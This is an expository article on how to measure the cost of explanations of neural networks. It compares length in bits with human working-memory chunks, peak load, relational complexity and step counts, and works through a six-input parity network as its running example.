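# Measuring the cost of an explanation by human working memory and effort

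## Why length in bits is a disputed measure of an explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training sets the weights automatically, and a large network has billions of them, so the engineers who trained it usually cannot say how it reaches a given answer. An explanation of a trained network describes how its inputs become its outputs, and is shorter or clearer than the network itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, present these explanations as circuit diagrams, lists of features, pseudocode or plain sentences.

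An explanation cost is one or more numbers measuring how demanding an explanation is for a given reader doing a given task. Researchers often use the explanation's length in bits, which has a well-developed theory behind it and which a computer can count. But people do not read in bits, so other researchers propose instead counting what a reader has to hold in mind, work through or already know.

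### Why an explanation needs a cost

If explanations are judged on accuracy alone, none can beat the full list of a network's weights, which reproduces every output exactly. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they had a complete description of a trained network, including every weight and elementary operation, yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such networks work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every network also has a "straightforward explanation" of any single output, which is the trace of the whole calculation on that input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

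A definition of explanation therefore needs a second quantity besides accuracy. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses an error measure, for how badly a simple model approximates the network on some region of inputs, and a complexity measure, Ω, such as the number of rules, the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights. A model with nearly the lowest possible error is an approximation of the network, but it counts as an explanation only if Ω is also low. The difficulty then lies in defining Ω, and the suggested versions count parts of the model without measuring anything about the reader.

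*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand, while a small one with tidy labels can be incomplete. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, treats this problem as close to fatal for the field. It argues that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that ideally fits in a person's short-term memory, perhaps less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were enough, the model itself could probably be far smaller. This is a serious worry about explaining a whole model at once, but less so about explaining one behaviour. The argument also depends on kilobytes being a measure of what short-term memory can hold, which is the point in dispute.

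### Description length and the two-part code

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with sequences 10,000 bits long. One repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line program prints it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly the shortest program that prints it has to contain the sequence itself. Regularity in data is what makes a short description possible, so the principle treats learning as compression. In its simplest form it picks the hypothesis H that minimises

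L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D | H) is the length of the data D when the sender can use the hypothesis to encode them. This is the two-part code. The second part is in effect a list of corrections, because only the hypothesis's errors need coding. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities it equals −log₂ P(D | H), so data that the hypothesis made likely cost little. Grünwald's standard case is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line is cheap to state and needs many corrections, a high-degree polynomial through every point needs none but has a long list of coefficients, and the total is smallest somewhere in between.

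We can score an explanation of a network by treating the explanation as the hypothesis and the network's outputs as the data. The full list of weights takes a huge number of bits to state but needs no corrections. An empty explanation takes no bits to state, but its corrections are the entire table of outputs. An explanation that is wrong on one input out of 64 needs about six extra bits to identify that input. These numbers depend on the code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that even writing down a network's own weights requires choosing a precision, and that this choice affects the trade-off.

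Counting bits gives a way to compare explanations, as a worked example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* shows. The paper is from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of networks. The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, one for each input. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit of explanation but lowers the total to about 107.25, because an OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs. A pattern in the NOT gates adds 15 bits of explanation and barely lowers the total, to 107.17. A matching pattern in the AND and OR gates adds another 7 bits and shows that the circuit's bottom half is the exact negation of its top half. Since anything OR its negation is TRUE, no surprise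 remains, and the total is 23 bits. By the same accounting, a lookup table counts as an explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

Some evidence suggests that shortness and understanding are correlated. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues constructed proofs about the performance of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Proofs that drew on less understanding of the mechanism tended to be longer, a correlation they call suggestive. But they measured understanding by counting the free parameters that a proof's assumptions left over, so the result relates one count to another and involves no reader.

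Length in bits is disputed because it measures what it takes to store and send an explanation, whereas a reader has to use it. Two texts of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are to use. For example, a person can read a page of English but not a compressed file of the same size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard good explanations as compressions, but they grant that it is not obvious that a zip file gives more understanding than the original. Lillicrap and Kording make the same point about neural networks. Engineers can shrink image classifiers to about 100,000 free parameters, but the results are "not in any meaningful sense human understandable."

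### Faithfulness and simulatability

The corrections in the two-part code above apply to outputs, but an explanation can get every output right and still misdescribe the network. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations (the numbers its units pass on) layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is much harder to check, but it is usually the kind that matters to anyone who wants to intervene on the network.

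Simulatability relates more directly to the reader's effort than length in bits does. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposed that for a person to fully understand a model, they should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in "reasonable" time. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human limits narrow enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is inherently interpretable, and a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also noted that simulatability may need to be divided into two kinds, based on total model size and the computation needed for one prediction, since a tree's size can grow much faster than the path a reader follows from root to leaf. Description length reflects the tree's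 total size and can entirely miss the effort of following that path.

Later researchers turned simulatability into a test score that measures how well a person can predict a model's output on a new input when given the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The reader first gets the task and the explanation, then sees some examples with the model's predictions, and finally guesses the model's predictions on new examples. The score is the share of correct guesses. In *ConSim*'s experiments, a language model stands in for the person.

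Working memory holds the information a person is actively using. It can hold only a few chunks, which are groups of elements the person already knows as units. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes the rarity of simulatable models to this kind of limit, because models quickly exceed it.

### The parity network and four accounts of it

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the disagreement concrete. The parity network has six inputs, x1 to x6, each 0 or 1. It has six hidden units, h1 to h6, and each of them adds up all six inputs. Unit h_k fires, meaning that it outputs 1, when the sum is at least k, and otherwise it outputs 0. The network's output is

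h1 − h2 + h3 − h4 + h5 − h6

which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Take the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The sum is 3, so h1, h2 and h3 fire and the rest do not. The output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1, which is right, because three is odd. A fourth 1 among the inputs would switch on h4 and bring the output back to 0.

Training does not reliably find this textbook construction. In cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, a trained four-input network got all 16 cases right, but only two of its four hidden units had become clean threshold detectors. The other two responded most at intermediate counts. With six inputs, only one training run in five succeeded.

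Here are four accounts of the parity network, with a simple count of their length. Texts take eight bits per character. The table takes one bit per row, since the rows can follow a fixed order and only the outputs need writing down.

| Account | What the reader gets | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | A table of all 64 inputs with their outputs | 64 |
| B | `hk=1 if sum>=k; output h1-h2+h3-h4+h5-h6` | 320 |
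| C | "count the ones and say whether the count is odd" | 376 |
| D | "start at even and flip at every one" | 280 |

By this count the table ranks first by a wide margin and C ranks last, an order few human readers would accept. The order depends partly on the code and partly on the size of the example. The table doubles in length with every added input, and from nine inputs on, at 512 rows, it is longer than C, whose wording never changes. But even explanations of equal length can differ in how hard they are to use. The question "Odd sum?" has eight characters, so it takes 64 bits, the same as the table's column of outputs, which begins 0110100110010110. Both determine the output for every input. Anyone who reads English and knows what an odd number is can apply the question in seconds, while a reader with only the column must first work out which of the 64 digits belongs to the input at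 hand.

All four accounts predict the output on all 64 inputs, so their corrections are zero and their behavioural faithfulness is perfect. They differ in how they describe the inside of the network. B gives the network's own steps. C is a fair summary of those steps, because the number of hidden units that fire equals the number of ones. A contains no steps. D gives the wrong steps, because the reader goes through the inputs in order and keeps track of whether the number of ones so far is even or odd, whereas the network takes in all six inputs at once and has no unit that stores the parity of, say, the first three. If a trained network computed parity in some quite different way, A, C and D would serve just as well, but B would be false.

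### Cost as a function of explanation, reader and task

Which account takes the least effort to use depends on what the reader wants to do. Suppose the reader wants to predict the network's output when an engineer forces h4 to 0 while five of the inputs are 1. Using B, the reader can calculate the output as 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, which the intact network never produces. The other three accounts do not mention h4, so the reader cannot work out the answer from them with any amount of effort.

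It depends on the reader too. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a research programme in which an explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person, because an algorithm will read it and use it to estimate the network's average output. For such a reader, working memory is beside the point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar view from philosophy of science: the best explanation is relative to the concepts the interpreter starts with and to what the interpreter wants to do with it. So the quantity to look for has three arguments,

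cost(E, R, T)

for an explanation E, a reader R and a task T. Description length, once the code is fixed, has only the first. Adding the other two has a price. ARC counts it as an advantage of surprise accounting that both of its parts come in bits, and a cost in items remembered or minutes spent has no obvious exchange rate with bits of corrections. Faithfulness then needs a separate score.

A measure of this kind has to pass three tests. The first is that it must be defined well enough that two people who apply it to the same explanation, reader and task get the same number. Such a definition is hard to give. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list parsimony, the number of entities an explanation posits, alongside description length and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They warn that different forms of simplicity may rank explanations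 differently, and that it is not always clear what counts as an entity.

It must also be measurable, and asking readers how clear they found an explanation is probably not an adequate measure. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) ran simulation tests of five explanation methods, and users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not appear to predict whether it helped them anticipate the model's behavior.

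A measure of an explanation must also be hard to game, since people and algorithms will search for explanations that score well. ARC's first criterion could be gamed because an explanation of a network's average output could simply state the average. ARC then required accurate estimates across many randomly chosen contexts, so that writing down one number in advance is no longer enough.

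## Counting what a reader must hold in mind

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) gives the classic reasons for thinking that the limit on working memory is not a fixed number of bits. If it were, description length would be a fair measure of the burden an explanation puts on a reader.

### Bits and chunks

Miller looked at the span of immediate memory, which is the longest list a person can repeat back after hearing it once. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry about 23 bits at 3.3 bits each. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so if memory held a fixed 23 bits, people should be able to repeat 23 binary digits but only two or three such words. Hayes tested this and found spans of about nine binary digits and about five words, or 9 bits and 50 bits. Each word carried about ten times as much information as a binary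 digit, yet the span was less than half shorter. Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, such as digits or words, almost regardless of how many bits each chunk carries.

Some human limits can be measured in bits. Listeners asked to name single tones by pitch start to confuse them once there are more than about six, or 2.5 bits, and Miller found similar limits for loudness and saltiness. But following an explanation depends far more on memory than on telling tones apart.

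If memory holds chunks, people can fit more bits into it by making the chunks bigger. Miller describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith. The 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 are twice as many as most people can repeat. Split into threes, with each three named by a number from 0 (for 000) to 7 (for 111), they become 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6, which most people can manage. Smith had 20 people study such schemes for five or ten minutes. Their spans for binary digits increased in every case, but by less than the arithmetic predicted, apparently because they lost some digits while translating others. Smith then practised alone until the translation was almost automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

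The same trick works on the parity network's table. Its column of 64 outputs splits into 16 groups of four, and every group is either 0110 or 1001. If we call 0110 p and 1001 q, the resulting 16 letters split into four groups, each either pqqp or qppq. If we call those P and Q, the whole column is PQQP. A reader who has learnt the four definitions can hold the entire table as four letters.

### What counts as one chunk

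Miller suspected that the many sevens in his paper were only a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence." Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later evidence and put the limit at three to five chunks, with an average of about four. On this view, people reach seven because they group some items as they listen, or rehearse the list under their breath. They hold only about four when experimenters prevent both, for instance by showing more items than anyone has time to group, or by making people repeat a single word aloud throughout. People also become markedly slower or less accurate once a task requires them to hold more than about four items.

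Any such figure depends on what counts as one chunk, and the theory can easily become circular. Someone who repeats the letters fbicbsibmirs has remembered either twelve letters or four familiar abbreviations (FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS). If a chunk is defined as whatever takes up one place in memory, then anyone who recalls more than expected must have used bigger chunks, and no result could count against the limit. Miller saw this problem in Hayes's five words, which were also about 15 speech sounds. He had only intuition to justify counting them as five.

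Cowan instead defines a chunk by what a person already knows, as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other chunks in use. Researchers can then identify chunks without relying on how much people recall in total. If recalling one item nearly guarantees recalling the next, the two probably belong to the same chunk. People also recite the items within a chunk quickly and pause between chunks, and they can report how they grouped a list.

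Better still, experimenters can create the chunks themselves. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words, such as "brick" and "hat", and compared their recall of lists of four pairs with lists of four single words. If memory is limited by the number of chunks, people should recall twice as many words from the pairs. They did, but only when they had to keep talking to block rehearsal and the scoring ignored the order of the words. When order counted, recall depended on both the number of words and the number of chunks.

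Such tests define chunks independently, but most of the studies behind the figure of four did not use them. Cowan infers from the design of each task that people could not have grouped the items, and takes the agreement between the results as support. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence for four is strongest for lists of unrelated items, under conditions that readers of explanations rarely face.

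Chunk boundaries are harder to find in explanations, because the parts of an explanation are deliberately related. The expression "hk=1 if sum>=k" in account B is probably one chunk for a programmer and several for most other people. Timing how a reader recites it might show how many chunks it is for that reader, but not for others.

### Chunking as compression

Some psychologists think that people form chunks by compressing what they hear, much as a computer compresses a file. Mathy and Feldman found that people remembered lists of digits better when the lists contained rising or falling runs. *Developmental Abilities to Form Chunks in Immediate Memory* (Mathy, Fartoukh and colleagues, 2016) reports that the lists people could hold in that study were about seven digits long, or three or four units after compression. If that is right, Miller and Cowan were measuring the same memory, Miller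 before compression and Cowan after.

Mathy and colleagues tried the idea on 374 children aged six to ten, using a version of the game Simon, in which players repeat a sequence of colours. To do this they needed to know how compressible each sequence was. Since description length depends on the code, they turned to algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence s, and estimated it as

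K(s) ≈ −log₂ m(s)

where m(s) is the probability that a randomly chosen program prints s. Children of all ages had longer spans for the simpler sequences, and the younger ones benefited as much as the older ones, so people seem to pick up such patterns without much training. One drawback is that the estimate gives only a number. It does not reveal the compressed code, so it cannot tell a researcher which chunks a child actually formed.

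A reader of an explanation usually has to calculate as well as remember. In *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression*, Mathy, Chekaf and Cowan (2018) gave 94 students series of coloured shapes to memorise. In half of the blocks, the students also had to judge whether a sum such as 7 + 2 = 10 was correct before each shape. The researchers measured how compressible a series was by counting the features in its shortest logical description. "Small white square, small black square" can be shortened to "small square", whereas "small white square, large black triangle" needs all six features. The sums cut the average span from 3.45 shapes to 1.94. The researchers had expected the sums to stop people from using the patterns too, but compressibility helped to a similar extent with or without them. Someone who has to do arithmetic while following an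 explanation may therefore be able to hold closer to two items than four, but can still benefit from a pattern.

The best evidence for measuring memory in bits comes from an experiment on colours. Norris and colleagues report that Brady, Konkle and Alvarez showed people displays of eight colours in four pairs, with some pairs much more common than others. As people learnt the common pairs, they remembered more colours. Brady and colleagues then measured the displays with a Huffman code, which gives shorter codes to more common symbols. Measured in those bits, people's capacity stayed constant throughout the experiment, so they remembered more colours because practice had given them a better code.

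Familiar groups could also help without taking up less room. A person might store every word separately and use knowledge of familiar groups to work out any word whose memory has faded. Psychologists call this redintegration. Norris and colleagues separated the two possibilities by looking at the other words on the list. Memory for those words should improve if a familiar pair takes up one place instead of two, because that frees a place for another word, but not if people merely reconstruct the pair.

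In their first experiment, 28 people learnt pairs such as "oil can" and then saw lists of seven words containing up to three of these pairs. They recognised about 80% of the words from pairs and about 73% of the single words, however many pairs the list contained, as redintegration predicts. A second experiment with more training gave the same pattern, and a third, in which people recalled the words in order, gave only doubtful signs of compression. But in the last experiment, which used groups of three words instead of pairs, people remembered single words better the more triples a list contained. The share of all words recalled in the right position rose from 55% with no triples to 94% with two.

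Norris and colleagues think that chunking takes extra work, because a person has to recognise the group, replace it with something shorter and later unpack it. For a group of only two words, the memory saved may not make up for this work. They cite an older experiment in which people spent nine days learning to read binary digits by Smith's method and then did worse than two groups using other methods. The extra work also makes it uncertain that a chunk takes up exactly one place in memory. When Norris and colleagues simulated their results, a model that treated each triple as a single item fitted well, but for one experiment so did a version in which a triple took up to one and a half times as much space as a single word.

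Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, measured how long it takes to unpack a chunk. They showed people eight colours. When the colours came in four fixed pairs, estimated capacity rose from 3.48 colours to 4.79, but correct answers took longer, 1,291 milliseconds instead of 1,108. In a further experiment, some trials required an answer within one second, and on those the advantage nearly vanished, with a capacity of 2.41 colours with pairs and 2.28 without. Huang and Awh infer that people hold a label for each pair and retrieve the colours only when they need them. If so, using a familiar concept in an explanation reduces how much the reader must hold in memory but adds a step whenever the reader needs the concept's contents.

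Bits can also be measured in the reader's own code, where an item to which the reader gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A familiar phrase such as "odd number" would then take few bits and an arbitrary string many, which could explain why people find a patterned list easier than a random one of the same length. Hayes's experiment still rules out a fixed limit in bits, because no code, including whatever code people have in their heads, can average less than about 10 bits a word when words come at random from a list of 1,000. People held about 50 bits of these words but only 9 bits of binary digits. Bits in a human code seem to work for comparing material of one kind, such as pairs of colours, and the number of chunks works better across different kinds. Chunks are therefore the better measure for an explanation that mixes words, symbols and graphs.

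### Peak load

In a memory-span experiment people have to hold the whole list. Readers of an explanation can usually take it piece by piece and forget what they no longer need, so what matters is how much they have to hold at the worst moment. Let M_t be the set of chunks that the reader must still have in mind after step t because some later step needs them. Then

peak load = the largest value of |M_t| over all steps t

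where |M_t| is the number of chunks in the set. This is quite different from total size. Someone adding up a printed column of 100 numbers deals with 100 items, but only ever has to remember the running total, so the peak load is 1. A rule that requires five results at once is far shorter and has a peak load of 5.

Peak load depends on the order in which the reader does the steps. Suppose a reader has account B and the input on the page, has counted the ones, and now needs the output h1 − h2 + h3 − h4 + h5 − h6. A reader who works out all six values before combining them must hold six things. A reader who adds or subtracts each value as soon as it is ready holds only three: the count of ones, the running total and the current value. It seems natural to define peak load by the best available order, but readers may not find that order themselves, and a good explanation would probably tell them.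 The reader could also replace the six values with the number of units that are on, which is most of the change from account B to account C.

The count also depends on whether the reader has paper. Cowan excludes experiments in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can then clear their memory and fill it again. Readers of a printed explanation can do the same. A reader of B who has a pencil can write down each result, and so never has to hold more than one at a time.

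The table shows the peak load of each of the four accounts. In the first two columns, the reader can see the account and the input on the page and marks their place with a finger. In the last column, the reader has just read the account, can no longer see it, and hears the six inputs one at a time.

| Account | On the page | On the page, with a pencil | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (table) | 1 | 1 | 65 |
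| B (hidden units) | 3, or 6 in the worse order | 1 | 6 |
| C (count, then odd or even) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D (flip at every one) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is higher because it includes the instructions. For D, the reader holds the instruction to flip and the current state. For C, the reader holds two instructions (count the ones, then check whether the count is odd) and the running count. For B, the reader holds the rule for the units, the alternating signs, the number of the current unit, the sum, the running total and the current value. For A, the reader holds all 64 outputs and a running row number, although recoding the outputs as PQQP and holding the four definitions can reduce this to about 9 chunks. These figures treat each instruction as one chunk, which suits a reader who is comfortable with a little algebra. A reader who had to split the rule for the units in two would hold 7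 chunks for B.

When the reader works from memory, the accounts rank roughly as expected, with C and D within Cowan's limit of four and A and B above it. When the reader can consult the page, the table ties with C and D, even though using it may require searching through 64 rows. Peak load does not reflect this search because the reader forgets each row as soon as it fails to match. The search needs its own count, and researchers have tested counts of operations separately.

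Some evidence suggests that keeping track of more things is harder even when storage is plentiful. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) trained a transformer on a memory task and gave it access to everything earlier in the sequence. The task still became harder to learn as the number of symbols to maintain at once increased. The researchers suggest that the human limit may come from the difficulty of learning to manage memory rather than from a lack of space. Results from a computer model are only weak evidence about people, but they fit with measuring an explanation by the most items a reader must hold in mind at once rather than by its length.

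### Variables that must be related at once

Relating several values in a single step is a separate difficulty from holding them in mind. Cowan counts the psychologist Graeme Halford among those who propose separate limits for storage and processing. Halford's measure, relational complexity, is the number of variables a person must consider together in one mental step. "Larger than" relates two variables, and addition relates three: the two numbers and their sum. People can reduce the number by chunking several variables into one or by splitting a task into successive steps.

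In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford and three colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once by asking them to interpret statistical interactions shown in bar graphs. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another, as when icing improves a chocolate cake but not a carrot cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake is fresh. They chose interactions because people have to consider all the variables together and can hardly break the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. They concluded that a person can relate about four variables at most.

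Parity with six inputs is a six-way interaction, because whether changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises or lowers the output depends on all five other inputs. Judging by the 2005 results, nobody should be able to read the rule off a bar graph of the 64 outputs as a single relation. Yet account D is easy to follow because it splits the problem into six steps, each relating only the old state, the next input and the new state. A network with high-order interactions is therefore not necessarily hard to explain. It is hard to explain when no one has found a way to split the interactions into smaller steps, or when the reader needs to see the whole relation at once.

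John Sweller, an educational psychologist, uses a related measure for teaching materials called element interactivity, which is the number of elements a learner has to process together because they affect one another. A list of foreign words may be long, but its element interactivity is low because a student can learn each word by itself. Word order has higher element interactivity because the student has to consider several words of a sentence together. To count the interacting elements in a task, a researcher has to assume what the learner already knows, because an equation that is one element to a practised reader of algebra is several to a beginner. Researchers who make different assumptions will get different counts, which is the same problem as with chunk boundaries. Terms that an explanation defines for its own use also add to the count until the reader has learnt them, and experiments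 on decision rules have measured this effect directly.

### Visual chunks in plotted explanations

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) developed a formula for counting the chunks in explanations of machine-learning models. They worked with generalized additive models, which predict by adding up one curve for each input feature. In a model of house prices, for example, one curve might show how the price changes with the number of rooms and another how it changes with the crime rate. The explanation is a grid of graphs showing these curves.

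Earlier research on graphs had found that people take longer to understand a line that keeps changing direction. Abdul and colleagues therefore divide each curve at its turning points. A curve with n turning points has n + 1 visual chunks, so one that rises, falls and rises again has three. Some features have a straight-line effect, and the display can show these either as a straight line in a graph of their own or as a bar in a shared chart. The formula for cognitive load is

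load ∝ V + αS + βB

where V is the number of chunks in all the curves together, S is the number of straight-line graphs and B is the number of bars. The weights α and β convert straight lines and bars into chunks of a curve. Although the idea comes from research on memory and graph reading, this is a measure of total size and not of peak load, since it adds up everything on the page.

To find the weights, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as each studied one of 27 displays, knowing they would have to answer questions without it. A model using the numbers of graphs, chunks and bars, together with each person's age and accuracy of recall, explained 34% of the variation in the logarithm of this time. The researchers report α = 1.83 and β = 0.686. The β value does not match their own equation, which counts a bar as about 1.2 chunks of a curve. It looks more like the weight of a bar relative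 to a straight-line graph.

A more serious problem is that the curved graphs all had about the same number of chunks, between three and four on average, so the data could barely distinguish the effect of more chunks from that of more graphs. When both counts are in the equation, extra graphs add to the reading time and extra chunks slightly reduce it. The researchers suggest that people process the chunks of a curve in batches, in which case the turning points don't mark the units people actually use.

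COGAM then searches for models that are both accurate and light to read, but it does not penalise the number of chunks during training. What training minimises is

squared error + λ Σ ∫ f_i″(t)² dt

where f_i is the curve for feature i and its second derivative f_i″ measures how sharply the curve bends. A larger λ gives smoother curves, which will usually have fewer turning points. The algorithm also drops the features that predict least and straightens those that are nearly straight already, fitting a model for each combination. The chunk formula comes in only at the end, when a designer compares the finished models and picks one. There is a practical reason to prefer this arrangement, since curvature changes smoothly as a curve changes, whereas the number of turning points jumps.

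The main test used Boston house prices and 398 people who had passed a graph-reading test. Each person saw one of three displays: a simple bar chart, a full set of curves, or a COGAM mixture chosen to have about as low a mental load as the bars and be about as accurate as the curves. People read the mixture as fast as the bars and faster than the curves. Afterwards, they could reproduce the mixture and the bars from memory better than the curves. But their ratings of mental effort did not differ between the displays.

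The researchers then let people see the display again and asked how much the price would change if one feature changed by a given amount. This time the order reversed, and errors were smallest with the full set of curves, larger with the mixture and largest with the bars. Some participants complained that the bars left them to do the arithmetic, whereas they could read the answer off a curve. This is what one would expect if the number of chunks matters mainly when people have to remember an explanation. When they can see it, the amount of work left for them matters more, and a display with fewer chunks can leave more work.

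Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, tested the count of chunks on single curves, which avoids the confusion between chunks and graphs. They showed 144 plots without labels to 57 people, who rated the mental effort of each on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of visual chunks accounted for 69% of the variation in the average ratings. A plain count of peaks and troughs, which they call kinks, did slightly better at 73%. Taking logarithms raised these figures to about 86% for both, and led to the formula

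rated effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

When people had to choose which of two plots was more demanding, the chunk count did less well. It matched 71% of their choices, the lowest of the five measures, while the length of the line did best at 78%. The study also relied almost entirely on ratings, which can be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps, as the simulation tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* suggested. However, Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which the plots with higher predicted effort caused more people to misread values.

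Because of the logarithm, each extra kink adds less to the predicted rating than the one before. A curve with six kinks gets 4.40, and one with 50 gets only 7.14. Readers likely stop following the individual turns and take in the whole line as a single jagged shape, since we would expect holding every piece separately to become difficult at around four pieces and hopeless soon after. One participant in the COGAM study, trying to recall the full set of curves, remembered that some of them "didn't seem much different from random noise." That impression is easy to remember but contains almost nothing of what the curves were meant to explain.

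## Counting the steps a reader must work through

A short text can take a lot of work to follow. The phrase "the last digit of the millionth prime number" takes a few seconds to read, but finding that digit by hand would take most people years. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives a more formal example, a cellular automaton. This is a row of black and white cells that all update at each tick according to a fixed rule. The rule can be written in a line or two, but to follow the middle cell for N ticks, a person presumably has to update its neighbours too, so the number of updates grows in proportion to N². For 1,000 ticks, that is on the order of a million updates. Neither description length nor peak load reflects this work, because the text is short and each update involves only a few cells.

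An explanation's step count is the number of elementary operations a reader performs to apply it to one input. Unlike peak load, it includes the search through the parity table. Deciding what counts as an elementary operation is difficult.

### Steps in the four accounts of parity

If each addition, subtraction or comparison counts as one step, a reader of account B who imitates the network exactly on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 needs 41 steps. Adding up the six inputs again for each of the six hidden units takes 30 additions, comparing the sums with the thresholds takes 6 comparisons, and combining the results takes 5 more additions and subtractions. A sensible reader would notice that the sum is the same for every unit and work it out once, which reduces the count to 16.

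C takes 6 steps, with 5 additions and a check for oddness. D also takes 6, one decision for each input about whether to flip. If the reader goes down A's table until a row matches, A takes 45 steps, because this input is in row 45.

We could also add a step for every digit the reader looks at. Or we could count each practised routine as one step, since most people can recognise three ones at a glance and find an entry in an ordered table without starting from the top.

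| Account | Operations only | Operations and digits read | Practised routines as one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (table) | 45 | 123 | 1 |
| B, adding afresh for each unit | 41 | 77 | 17 |
| B, adding once | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| C (count, then odd or even) | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| D (flip at every one) | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The table lists the outputs from the most demanding account to the least. C needs fewer steps than B whichever way we count. The figures in the last column, like chunk boundaries, depend on how practised the reader is.

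Computer scientists usually avoid this problem by asking how the count grows with the number of inputs, n. B takes n² + n − 1 operations if the reader redoes the addition each time and 3n − 2 if not, C and D take n, and a search through A can take 2ⁿ. At 20 inputs these come to 419, 58, 20 and over a million, and counting the digits as well would not change their order. But growth rates are less useful for small explanations, which are the only ones people can work through by hand.

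A step count needs a list of permitted operations, fixed before anyone writes the explanation. Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, told Filan (2025) in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that if researchers measure an explanation by the number of nodes in a diagram of the computation, someone could draw a single node that runs the whole network. "Run the network" is likewise a single instruction in English. For human readers, the list should probably contain only things they can do without further instructions.

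### Running time in the formal measures

Algorithmic information theory, the field behind the estimate of K(s) for colour sequences, also has measures that account for running time. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed one called logical depth. In its simplest version, the logical depth of a string x is the running time of the shortest program that prints x. In *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett justifies this definition by treating the shortest program as the string's most plausible explanation, so the program's running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history.

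This version is fragile, because a program only a few bits longer might run far faster. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives a sturdier definition that allows s extra bits:

depth_s(x) = the smallest running time of any program p that prints x and has |p| ≤ K(x) + s

where |p| is the program's length and K(x) is the length of the shortest one. Bennett's final definition differs slightly, as *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains: it takes the fastest program that nobody could shorten by more than about s bits. By either definition, a random string is shallow, because its shortest program simply contains the string and takes little longer to run than to read. The parity network's column of outputs is shallow too, since a short program can print it quickly. Deep strings are those with short descriptions that take a long time to unfold.

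*Feasible Depth* summarises Bennett's slow-growth law for logical depth as the rule that no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one. So if a network's behaviour is deep, any explanation that lets a reader work out that behaviour quickly must also be deep. Someone must have done the work beforehand and stored the results, as in a printed table of prime numbers.

The observer in this definition is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that never makes a mistake. It also has to use a program close to the shortest, whereas a person would rather read an extra page than do an extra hour's calculation. Logical depth can't be computed in general, because K(x) can't be. Logical depth is better suited to describing how much work a behaviour inherently involves than to scoring a particular explanation of it.

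Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, lets length and time trade off against each other:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂(running time of p), over all programs p that print x

Doubling a program's running time counts the same as adding one bit to its length. This makes sense for someone who must find the program by trying every candidate, because one more bit doubles the number of candidates, and doubling the running time doubles the work of testing each.

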